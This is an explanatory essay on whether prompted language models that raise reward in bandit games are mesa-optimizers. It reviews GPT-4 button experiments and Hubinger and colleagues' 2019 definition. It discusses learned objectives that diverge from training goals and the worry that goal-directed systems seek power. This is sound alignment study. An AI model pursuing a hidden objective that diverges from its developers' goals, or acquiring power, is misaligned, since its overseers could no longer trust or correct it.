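# Whether Prompted Language Models That Maximize Reward in Context Are Mesa-Optimizers

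## Bandit problems and decision-making by a prompted model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and users steer the model through its prompt, the text they give it. If the prompt includes earlier attempts at a task and the reward for each, the model's later attempts sometimes receive higher rewards, even though its weights haven't changed.

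That improvement looks much like learning to pursue a goal, and researchers disagree about what produces it. Training may have produced a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Much of the evidence comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value. Researchers understand good play in these problems well, so they can compare a model's choices with it.

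### The prompting loop

A language model only outputs text, so using one to make decisions requires a program around it. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) built a simple one in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* Their prompt describes a room with five buttons, blue, green, red, yellow and purple, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. It states the number of rounds and the goal of maximizing total reward. It also includes the history so far (blue gave 1, green gave 0) and a request to name the next button. The program reads the color in the model's reply, draws a reward for that button, adds the result to the history and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the rounds run out.

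The network doesn't change between rounds, so when the model answers in round 13, its only information about round 12 is what the prompt contains. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, express this in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action. A prompted model's policy depends on its weights, the task description and a context made of past attempts with their rewards. The weights and the description stay fixed while the context grows, so the policy can change from one attempt to the next.

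Studying the loop takes many queries. Each round is a separate query, and because the rewards are random, an experimenter learns very little from a single run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used roughly 200,000 queries on one model, GPT-3.5.

Whoever writes the program also decides what the context contains. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, lists demonstrations, compressed summaries, value estimates and feedback in ordinary language as options besides the bare record of actions and rewards. The choice affects what a good result can prove, because a table of average rewards spares the model the counting it would have to do from a raw list of rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried both formats. They also varied the story (buttons or advertisements), the framing (neutral, or with a hint to balance exploring and exploiting), the form of the answer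 (one button or a set of probabilities) and whether the model could reason in writing, for a total of 32 prompt designs.

In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or records in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-3. If a prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a new input, a model will often produce a sensible output, although nobody set out to train it to do regression. In in-context reinforcement learning, the prompt holds past actions and their rewards. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term to work by Laskin and colleagues and use it to mean that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output. They treat improvement with a longer context as a consequence. A looser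 usage applies the term to the improvement alone, whatever the mechanism. Experimenters can check for this improvement by observing the model's behavior.

Laskin and colleagues trained their network on the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents. The network had thousands of examples of an agent getting better, so its own improvement is interesting but not very mysterious. General-purpose language models had no training of this kind, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that results on purpose-built networks do not show whether ordinary language models explore.

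### Base models, further training and written reasoning

The term "language model" covers systems trained in rather different ways. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides model training into pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior. Developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions being followed and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights toward answers that people prefer. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

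Whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning matters for any claim about an inner objective. A base model's weights were never trained on reward, so if it picks high-reward buttons, it does so because those picks resemble a likely continuation of the text. Reinforcement learning does adjust a model's weights according to reward, and could have given it a tendency to seek reward. The models in the button experiments (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a chat version of Llama 2) had all gone through post-training, so their successes and failures don't necessarily carry over to base models.

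The prompts also differ in what the model may write before it answers. With the plainest prompt in the button experiments, the model must name a color immediately, with no explanation. Other versions invite it to think step by step first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. (GPT-4 did not reliably do so, so the experimenters repeated the invitation at the end of the prompt.) A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token takes one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. If the model must name the color immediately, any comparison of the five buttons has to happen within that short computation. If it can reason in writing first, it can write down an average for each button, and later passes can read those averages and compare them. Some or all of the search may then happen in the written text, where a reader can follow it,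 though the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

Experimenters also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so any exploration has to come from how it processes the record. At temperature 1 the program samples from the model's probabilities, so the model can choose a neglected button by chance alone.

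### The bandit problem and regret

Bandit problems are named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which a player has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the player picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The player sees only that reward, not what the other arms would have given. The original application was medical trials, where a doctor who gives a patient one drug does not find out how the same patient would have done on another.

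Some bandit problems pay well whatever one does, so total reward is a poor measure of skill. The usual measure is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms chosen, then

R(T) = T × μ(best) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The formula uses the true averages of the arms, not the rewards that happen to be drawn. The experimenter who set up the problem can compute it, but the player, who doesn't know the averages, cannot. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main problem, the best of five arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. Each wrong choice therefore adds 0.2 to the regret. Over 100 rounds, a player who always picks a wrong arm accumulates regret of 20, and one who picks at random accumulates 16 on average.

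*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts bandit problems with passive learning, in which the learner only has to generalize from the data it is given. In a bandit problem, the player's choices determine what data it gets. The player can exploit, choosing the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, choosing an arm that may be worse in order to learn more about it. A player who only exploits may settle on the wrong arm, and one who only explores never uses what it has learned.

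### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

The greedy rule tries each arm once and then only exploits, always picking the arm with the highest average reward so far.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for ignorance. It gives each arm the score

average reward so far + √(C / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm and C sets the size of the bonus, and it picks the arm with the highest score. A rarely tried arm has a large bonus, so it can come out on top even with a poor record. The bonus has a statistical basis. Slivkins shows, for bonuses of the form √(2 log T / n), that an arm's observed average lies within that distance of its true average with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The score is then an optimistic but defensible estimate of the arm's value. In short experiments this is very cautious: with 100 rounds and one try, the bonus is about 3, three times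 the largest possible reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set C to 1 instead, a rule of thumb that tends to work well in practice.

Thompson sampling explores at random, and it explores more when it is more uncertain. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward and updates it after every reward. In the button experiments, it starts by assuming that every average between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each round, it draws one value at random from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Arms that have been tried only a few times have wide distributions, so they sometimes have the highest draw. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the algorithm picks the best arm nearly every time.

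With suitable settings, UCB and Thompson sampling both keep total regret over T rounds with K arms to the order of √(K T log T). This grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The greedy algorithm has no such guarantee.

### How Greedy gets locked out

Take the five arms above and let Greedy try each of them once. The best arm pays 0 with probability 0.4. All four of the others pay 0 with probability 0.6⁴, about 0.13, so at least one of them pays 1 with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, about 0.87. The chance that both things happen is

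0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35.

In that case Greedy never pulls the best arm again, because it picks the arm with the highest average reward and the best arm's average is 0. Some other arm has an average above 0, and it will stay above 0 because the average of an arm that has produced a reward even once can fall toward 0 but can't reach it. Over 100 rounds Greedy chooses correctly once and loses 0.2 on each of the other 99, for a regret of 19.8.

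Playing longer does not correct this error, as more data usually would, because the extra rounds only produce data about the wrong arms. After ten thousand rounds, Greedy may have an accurate estimate of 0.4 for the average reward of the arm it keeps choosing, but its estimate for the best arm still rests on one unlucky draw. It never tries the best arm again, so its loss grows by 0.2 every round for as long as the game lasts. Trying each arm several times at the start makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out.

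The figure of 0.35 covers only lock-outs that the first five draws make certain. The best arm can also be locked out later, if it gives a reward of 1 at first and then has a bad run that drops its average reward below a rival's. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 games of 100 rounds and found that Greedy never chose the best arm in the second half of the game in 48% of games, against 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. They call it a suffix failure when the best arm is never chosen again after some round, and they look for the same pattern in language models.

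UCB recovers from the start that makes Greedy fail. Suppose each of five arms has been tried once, and one wrong arm paid 1 while the other four, including the best, paid 0. With C equal to 1, the arm that paid 1 scores 2 and the rest score 1, so UCB tries that arm again. If it now pays 0 twice, its average drops to 0.33 and its bonus to 0.58. Its score is then 0.91, which is below 1, so UCB returns to the other arms. Thompson sampling recovers through its random draws. Between an arm that paid 1 on its only try and an arm that paid 0, the arm that paid 0 gets the higher draw one time in six.

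A suffix failure by a language model is slightly weaker evidence than one by Greedy, because Greedy's rule is known and we can prove that it will never return to the best arm. For a model, we observe only that it did not return within the rounds played, and at a temperature above 0 it might have done so later.

### What good play would leave open

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when an agent with frozen weights improves on tasks very unlike its training tasks, memory cannot account for the improvement, and the "only plausible explanation" seems to be a reinforcement learning process in the forward pass. Moeini and colleagues present the same idea as a hypothesis. They also mention an alternative explanation for some older systems, which may have recognized the nearest familiar task and acted as if they were facing that one. The argument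 from novelty is even weaker for language models that do well in this loop, because their training text very likely includes textbook accounts of bandit problems and working code for UCB.

A model's improvement may not depend on the rewards. Kwon and colleagues let a model attempt programming problems and simulated science tasks repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. The model did better with this record than without it, but it did nearly as well when they deleted the scores or inverted them so that bad attempts had high scores. In a further test with six models and a fixed set of earlier attempts, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem showed a gain that depended on the scores being right. An earlier attempt at a program contains a lot of useful text besides its score, which may be why the score mattered so little.

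Bandit problems have the advantage that the name of a colored button contains nothing useful. If the experimenter places the best arm at random, a player who ignores rewards earns 0.44 per round on average in the five-arm problem, and anything reliably above that has to come from using the rewards. But a player can use rewards without searching. One who repeats a button that just gave a reward, and otherwise moves to another at random, settles at about 0.455 without ever comparing two arms. Greedy scores every arm and takes the maximum, which is a form of search, yet it permanently stops choosing the best arm a third of the time or more. So neither a high score nor a low one shows whether a model contains an optimizer or only behaves as if it did.

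## What would make a prompted model a mesa-optimizer

To tell that Greedy searches and that a player who repeats lucky buttons doesn't, we have to look at how each picks a button, not just at their scores. The standard definition of a mesa-optimizer also depends on how a system chooses, rather than how well it scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced both the term and this definition.

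### The 2019 definition

They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space", made up of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies, for those that do well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that another optimizer found. In machine learning that other optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps toward better results on a training objective. It has the name base optimizer. For the button game, this comes to four conditions:

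- A learned system. Training produced the process that does the optimizing, and no programmer wrote it in.
- A space of options. The system has several candidates to choose among, such as the five buttons or plans for the remaining rounds.
- An objective explicitly represented inside. Something in the system stands for how good an option is, such as an estimate of each button's reward.
- Selection by score. The system picks an option because it scores higher than the others.

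Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and their wording leaves some cases unclear. For example, at temperature 0, the program around a language model picks the most probable token from a very long list, which is selection by score. If that were enough, every language model would be an optimizer and the term would be useless. The scores have to measure how well each option meets the objective, but a token's probability, on its face, measures only how likely the token is to come next. Hubinger and colleagues also say that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it runs happens to be an optimizing one, and warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

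The base objective is the measure that training improves. For a base model, it is accurate prediction of the next token. The mesa-objective is the measure by which a mesa-optimizer scores its own options. With θ for the weights, π for a policy and E for an expected value, the relation between them is

θ* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = the π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training picks weights by how well the resulting policy does on the base objective, and the policy is whatever does best on the mesa-objective. Training never scores the mesa-objective directly, so it can settle on any mesa-objective whose policy does well on the training data. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns in mazes where every door is red. The agent may be choosing routes to doors or routes to red things, and we can't tell which from its behavior in those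 mazes.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimizers as "internal optimizers pursuing objectives that diverge from specified training goals". The 2019 definition doesn't require this divergence, so a network that searches for exactly what its developers trained it for is still a mesa-optimizer, though a well-aligned one. In prompted models, divergence arises easily and is not by itself a cause for alarm. A base model learned to predict text, so if it searches for button rewards, its objective has already diverged from its training goal.

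### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a thing has been optimized to do and what the thing itself optimizes for. They use a bottle cap as an example. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They put most image classifiers in the same category, because training tuned them to make few errors but they don't in general perform a search.

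The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan was criticizing definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system missing or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap passes this test because the water would spill without it. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan criticized the same definitions using examples of optimizers that fail the test. A similar case can be constructed in the button game. Suppose a model searches for the best button, but a backup program would play just as well if the model were removed. Removing the model would not reduce the reward, so the model would fail the test even though it is optimizing.

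A bandit score is a test of this sort. It compares the reward the model earns with the reward from random play, and the bottle cap would pass an equivalent test, because we can credit anything with a goal on behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioral objective as the one its actions appear to serve. Even a bottle cap has such an objective, such as a function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. It is useless to know that the cap maximizes this function perfectly.

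On his podcast, AXRP (2021), Filan suggested to Hubinger that a behavioral definition might be easier to work with, since gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and researchers can say little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed with both observations but replied that two networks may behave identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by using heuristics, and then behave very differently in new situations. He added that which one training is more likely to produce depends on its biases, such as a preference for simple algorithms, and that one can't ask whether optimizers are simple without first saying what they look like inside. This is a good reason to define optimizers by mechanism, but it doesn't make the definition any easier to apply to a network that nobody knows how to interpret.

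### A looser use of the term

Researchers also use the term for models that don't choose actions. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. To predict well, the network had to use the earlier items to infer the rule generating the sequence.

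The idea is easiest to follow with single numbers. Let each observation be φ times the one before, with φ unknown. The loss over the context is

L(φ) = ½ × [(s₂ − φs₁)² + (s₃ − φs₂)² + …],

half the sum of the squared errors that φ would have made so far. From a starting guess φ₀, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

φ₀ + η × [(s₂ − φ₀s₁)s₁ + (s₃ − φ₀s₂)s₂ + …].

With a starting guess of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the context 1, 2, 4 gives a new value of 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for the next number is 2 × 4 = 8. The paper proves that a simplified version of a single attention layer, a standard component of a transformer, can carry out such a step with no change to the network's weights.

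Von Oswald and colleagues looked for traces of the procedure inside trained networks, since showing that a layer can do this doesn't show that trained networks do. The formula uses pairs of consecutive observations, but the network receives observations one at a time. After training, a simple decoder could read the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so the network had learned to form the pairs. This is modest evidence by itself, because other prediction methods would need the same pairs.

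They call the procedure a mesa-optimizer because the network acquired it in training, and they call L its mesa-objective. The options are values of φ, the score is prediction error, and nothing in the system chooses an action. A prompted model could be a mesa-optimizer in this loose sense without searching over buttons. It might use some such procedure to fit an estimate of each button's average to the record, and then pick a button by habit. In the strict sense, which is the one that matters for the button game, the options are actions and the score is their expected reward.

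### Whether consequences matter

Alignment researchers argued online about results like these. Some accepted that the networks were optimizing but thought this had little to do with the danger. The usual worry is that a system with goals about the world has reason to acquire power and resources. That worry applies only if the system's objective depends on the effects its outputs have in the world. A squared error over a list of numbers doesn't, and most functions are safe to optimize.

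Their opponents pointed out that the 2019 definition contains no such condition. If one were added, even gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce a loss, might not count as an optimizer. They agreed that the networks showed no sign of seeking power, but thought the result mattered because it removed one reason for doubt, that networks might be unable to learn any optimization algorithm.

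Another critic objected to the word "explicitly", because the attention layer never computes L. The layer adds up errors multiplied by observations, and this sum happens to be what gradient descent on a squared error requires. Nobody could instruct it to minimize absolute errors instead. If a fixed function counts as optimizing whatever it happens to improve, then every program optimizes something, which is the same problem the bottle cap example raised. On this view, a real optimizer has a target that one can swap for another. A defender of the looser use liked this idea but suspected that it had no clean cutoff. He asked whether a network would qualify if the prompt could switch it among three losses, or if someone had to edit a number inside the network to switch it.

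Others found the definition too narrow. People seldom list possible actions and score each one, so humans might not strictly meet the definition, even though Hubinger and colleagues give them as an example of mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, claims that the most useful definition doesn't require explicit search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they add in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

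The search condition is useful in practice for prompted models because it excludes those that have merely learned good habits for bandit problems. If these also counted as mesa-optimizers, there would be little left to investigate. The dispute over consequences matters less here. A model that presses a button because it expects a reward is weighing a consequence of its action, even though that consequence is a single digit in the next line of text.

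### The argument in four premises

The case for calling prompted models mesa-optimizers can be set out like this:

- P1. Prompted models raise their reward in context.
- P2. They do so by selecting actions for expected reward.
- P3. That selection is search on an internally represented objective.
- P4. Training, not a programmer, produced this process.
- Conclusion. They are mesa-optimizers.

Each premise after P1 is about the process described in the premise before it, so the argument fails if any premise is false. The premises may also hold for one model on one task and fail elsewhere, so no experiment will establish the conclusion for language models in general.

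P1 fails if reward doesn't rise as the record grows. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Is Enough* that it does, with answers improving consistently as scored attempts accumulated in the prompt. However, results on bandit problems are much less favorable.

A model selects for expected reward, as P2 claims, only if it would have chosen differently if the expected rewards had been different. Kwon and colleagues' experiment with inverted scores counts against P2 for programming problems, since the models improved nearly as much when bad attempts carried the high scores. Evidence that models mainly copy what they find in the record would also count against P2, and *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that direct in-context reinforcement learning is closer to ordinary in-context learning than to reinforcement learning. "Expected reward" in P2 has to cover all the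 remaining rounds, because if only the next round counted, good exploration would look like a failure to maximize.

P3 fails if the model chooses without comparing options. It might instead use an amortized heuristic, a rule fixed during training that maps situations to good actions. For example, the rule "press the same button again if it was just rewarded, otherwise switch" responds to rewards, which may be enough to satisfy a generous reading of P2, but it doesn't represent the value of any button. P3 also fails if the model estimates each button's value but doesn't use the estimates to choose.

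P4 fails if people built the search in. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that plans by searching a tree of possible futures within its own learned representation of the situation. TreeQN is an optimizer, but its designers built in the tree. The same goes for the mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues devised for their later experiments. It solves a least-squares problem exactly in one step, so a network that contains it would be optimizing even if training could never have discovered how. P4 looks like the safest premise for ordinary language models because they have no such component, though people also write the prompt and the surrounding program, which can supply much of the search.

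### Objectives that come from the prompt

In the button experiments, the experimenters prompt the model to maximize total reward. If the model then searches for the best button, its search uses an objective they gave it.

Arguably, this makes no difference. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select among its outputs, and the mesa-optimizer's internal workings entirely determine that criterion. Once the model has read the prompt, the instruction exists inside it as activations, the temporary values that the network computes from its input. If those values determine how the buttons score, then the objective used for scoring is inside the system, however it got there. The loss in von Oswald and colleagues' networks also depends on the context, since every term in it comes from the sequence the network is reading. For anyone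 who thinks a real optimizer must have a swappable target, an objective that changes with the prompt is a reason to count the model as one.

There is also a good case that a goal given in a prompt is not a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as one that the base optimizer found and the programmers did not specify directly. The goal of pressing the best button fits neither description, because a person specified it in plain English after training. In their formula, the mesa-objective depends only on the weights. With a prompt c, one would have to write O_mesa(π | θ, c), and a single set of weights would then have as many objectives as there are prompts. Their inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective agree with the base objective, which is hard to state without a single mesa-objective to compare. Training did produce a tendency to take on goals from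 text. If the model has a lasting objective of its own, it would have to be something more general, such as following instructions or continuing the text plausibly.

An optimizer must have an objective represented inside it, but the definition doesn't restrict where that objective comes from. An objective from the prompt is therefore enough when the question is whether the model runs a search, but it tells us very little about what training has led the model to pursue.

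Experimenters can try to identify the kind of objective by asking the model to collect as little reward as possible. If it switches to the worst button, the objective came from the prompt. If it understands the instruction but keeps pressing the buttons with high rewards, something in the weights favors reward, and that would be a mesa-objective in the full 2019 sense if the model uses search to pursue it. A prompt with no instruction, only a record of buttons and rewards, is harder to classify. The goal must then come from the model, but the model may have got it by guessing what the player in the record was trying to do.

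### Where the optimizer is located

"The model" can refer to a single forward pass, to the network together with the reasoning it writes, or to the network, its reasoning, and the program that runs the game. The argument can succeed for one of these and fail for another.

The 2019 definition describes a neural network that implements an optimization process, which on the plainest reading means that the optimization happens within a single forward pass. If the model must name a color immediately, the whole search has to fit into that pass. The network carries no memory over from earlier rounds, but in principle it doesn't need to, because it can work everything out again from the record each time.

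Written reasoning relaxes the limit on how much a model can compute before it answers. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network would be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer if it could save and recall intermediate results, since it would not have to finish a complicated computation before giving an output. Text can serve as this kind of memory. The same trained network writes every word and reads it back, so there is a case for treating the reasoning as part of the system. On the other hand, each pass adds only one token, and a search that anyone can read and edit halfway through is "internal" only in a weak sense. This objection seems to bear more on how worried one should be than on whether a search takes place, since a calculation done on paper is still a calculation.

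If the outer program is included, the combined system searches by acting. Over a hundred rounds, it tries buttons, records the results and may drift toward the good ones, much as a thermostat brings a room to the right temperature by switching the heating on and off. It evaluates buttons by pressing them, whereas internal search compares options before committing to one. In the plain version of the loop, the program only draws rewards and copies text, so it adds no selection of its own.

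That would change if the program asked the model for ten answers and kept the one with the highest score. The selection would then happen in code that people wrote, and P4 would be false of it. Hubinger and colleagues expected hard-coded search of this kind to reduce the benefit of learning a search inside the network.

### Three test cases

A lookup table could list every possible record of play, with a button next to each. A round of the five-button game has ten possible outcomes (five buttons, each with a reward or without), so 10⁹⁹ different records could precede the hundredth choice. If an enormous training run filled in the whole table with UCB's choices, P1 would be true, because the table would play as well as UCB, and P2 would be true at least in the sense that different rewards lead to different entries. P3 would be false wherever one draws the boundary, because the table compares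 nothing and contains no estimate of any button's value. Hubinger and colleagues write that a model which learns the right output for every input separately "will never be a mesa-optimizer". A new goal in the prompt could not redirect the table unless it had another set of entries for that prompt. No real network has room for such a table, but a network that plays well need not be searching, because a short rule can replace a great many entries.

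A model can instead write out UCB and follow it, noting an average and a bonus for each button, adding them, and naming the button with the highest total. This fits the definition very well if the written text is part of the system, because the system scores five options and chooses the highest. If the system is only a single forward pass, the most it does is pick the largest of five numbers already in its context, and it is debatable whether that counts as search.

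The UCB score differs from expected reward because it includes an exploration bonus. The model can follow the UCB procedure without estimating total reward, so the objective it represents may be only a proxy for the one in the prompt.

Whether P4 holds depends on where the model got the UCB formula. P4 fails if the formula was in the prompt, because the user then supplied the search. If the model produced the formula without help, it probably learned it from textbooks in its training data. P4 still holds in that case, even though people invented UCB, because it requires only that nobody programmed the search into the model. The written calculation may also have no effect on the answer. If an experimenter alters one of the written totals so that a different button comes out on top, and the model still names the original button, then it wasn't following UCB.

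The last case is a model that receives averages computed by outside code, as in one of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' prompt formats. If it names the button with the highest average, it is following the Greedy algorithm using those averages, and like Greedy it can permanently stop choosing the best button. Hubinger and colleagues discuss designs in which the network supplies an objective and programmers supply the search. Here the programmers supply the scores and the network makes the choice, so P4 is true of only part of the process.

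When the prompt contains a table of averages, the network has little left to do. It could score well by copying the label next to the largest number, a rule that would work equally well on a table of rainfall. A model that treated the numbers as rewards should also consider how many rounds are left, trying neglected buttons early in the game and avoiding them near the end. A good score with a table of averages is therefore weaker evidence for P3 than the same score with the raw record.

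## How well prompted models find the best action in bandit problems

P1 is the premise that prompted models raise their reward in context. An experimenter can test it by counting choices and rewards, without a theory of the model's internals, but the result depends on how well a model must perform to count as raising its reward. A model can earn more on average over many games than a player who ignores the rewards, yet fail to find the best arm in half of those games. UCB and Thompson sampling almost always find it. P2 requires performance close to that of these algorithms, because a player who chose actions for their expected reward over all the remaining rounds would not give up on an arm after one bad draw with 95 rounds to go.

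### The button experiments

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models released in 2023. Their results are now dated, but much of the later work uses their problem and measures. GPT-3.5 played 20 games of 100 rounds under each of 48 combinations of prompt design and temperature. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much to run, so it played only ten games under each of ten combinations. A chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights played ten games under each of 32 combinations.

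Total reward can't reliably tell good play from bad with so few games. Luck alone typically changes the average reward of a 100-round game by about 0.05, while typical games by UCB and Greedy differ by only about 0.03. The experimenters therefore looked for two patterns of choice that lead to low reward in the long run.

One is the suffix failure, which they measure over the second half of the game. The other is the uniform-like failure, in which the player keeps choosing all the arms about equally often, including the bad ones. To detect it, they multiply the least-chosen arm's share of rounds by the number of arms. The score is 1 if the choices are spread perfectly evenly and 0 if the player never chose some arm. For a good player, the score falls as the game goes on.

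The table shows GPT-4's results on the main five-button problem. It converts the evenness score into the number of times the least-used button was pressed, averaged over games. A greedy round is one where the player picks a button with the highest average reward so far. Reward is the median over games, on a scale where 0 is the average reward of a wrong button and 1 is that of the best button. Random play scores about 0.2.

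| Player | Games with a suffix failure | Presses of the least-used button | Greedy rounds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 5.6 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 3.6 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 1.0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.6 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.8 | 46% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, written reasoning added | 50% | 1.8 | 78% | 0.35 |
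| GPT-4, summary of the record instead of a raw list | 60% | 1.4 | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, hint to explore added | 70% | 1.0 | 59% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, answers as probabilities | 0% | 8.2 | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 1.8 | 93% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, reasoning and a reminder to reason | 0% | 6.6 | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt (a raw list of past rounds, no hint, no reasoning, temperature 0), GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in five games out of ten. With so few games, the true rate of these "suffix failures" could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. But a longer check of 20 games with 500 rounds each found them in more than 60% of games, so the problem is real and persists with more rounds. The column of presses suggests a more basic fault than Greedy's. Greedy tries every button at least once, but GPT-4 pressed its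 least-used button only 0.6 times per game on average, so it left at least one button untried in at least three of the ten games.

Reward alone is a misleading measure of how well these prompts worked. Over 100 rounds, the basic prompt scored 0.63, above UCB, and the one prompt that the experimenters count as a success scored only 0.47. GPT-4's games with the basic prompt fell into two groups. In some, it settled on the best button within a few rounds, more or less by luck, and from then on lost no reward to exploration. In the others, it hardly ever pressed that button. A hundred rounds is too short for the second group to lower the typical result, but in the 500-round games the basic prompt fell far behind both UCB and Thompson sampling.

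Asking GPT-4 for probabilities and having the program draw a button from them eliminated the suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures. In a follow-up with games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 kept gathering evidence but made little use of it. Its choices were spread as evenly at the end as they were early on, and it earned clearly less reward than the standard algorithms.

GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did much worse, with suffix failures at Greedy's rate or far above it. Small prompt changes had large effects on all three models, but the changes interacted, and the experimenters could not say which ones helped. P1 remains untested for base models, since none of the three was one.

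### The one prompt that worked

The successful prompt included an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation, a list of each button's number of presses and average reward, and two requests to reason in writing. The instruction may work by suggesting what kind of player to imitate. With this prompt, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in ten games and spread its presses across the buttons about as Thompson sampling does. Ten games is a small sample, though, since a player who fails a quarter of the time would get through ten games without a failure about once in 18 tries.

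Each part of the prompt seems to have mattered. With the summary alone, GPT-4 picked the button with the highest average in 99% of rounds, as one would expect if it simply read the largest number off the table, and it had suffix failures in six games out of ten. With the hint, the summary and a single invitation to reason, which it often ignored, GPT-4 still made this greedy choice in 93% of rounds. When the reminder got it to reason reliably, the share of greedy choices dropped to 69% and the suffix failures disappeared.

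Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested the effect of the summary alone, in 40 games of 200 rounds with it and 40 without. Suffix failures rose from 3% (one game) to 12% (five games) when GPT-4 had only the raw list. They conclude that outside summarizing is important, and that models may fail in complex settings where nobody knows how to summarize the record. But a gap that large would occur about one time in five if the summary made no difference.

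Better support for this conclusion comes from Park and colleagues, whose results Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe. They gave GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o the same five-button problem, with a record that a program had reweighted to correct for how often each button was chosen. Both models succeeded. Without the reweighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. In both studies, GPT-4 explored well only after ordinary code had done part of the statistics. If "the model" in P1 means the network and its own written reasoning, these successes are partly due to code outside the model.

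### Why GPT-4 was not simply playing Greedy

GPT-4 may have been playing Greedy with the basic prompt, since their failure rates are very close. An easier problem in the same study makes this plausible. It has four buttons, one that pays with probability 0.75 and three that pay with probability 0.25. Most of the GPT-4 prompts did well on it, and GPT-4 picked the button with the highest average in nearly every round. But this problem can't reveal much about exploration, because Greedy does well on it too. Greedy's opening draws lock it out of the best button in only about 14% of games.

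The resemblance breaks down on the harder problem. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 picked the button with the highest average reward in only 52% of rounds. It tended to press the same button for many rounds in a row, often one without the highest average. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe GPT-4's behavior under most prompts as nontrivial but flawed, neither greedy nor random. This makes P2 harder to defend. Passing over the button with the best average can still serve expected reward if it tests a neglected button, but GPT-4 hardly ever pressed the most neglected one.

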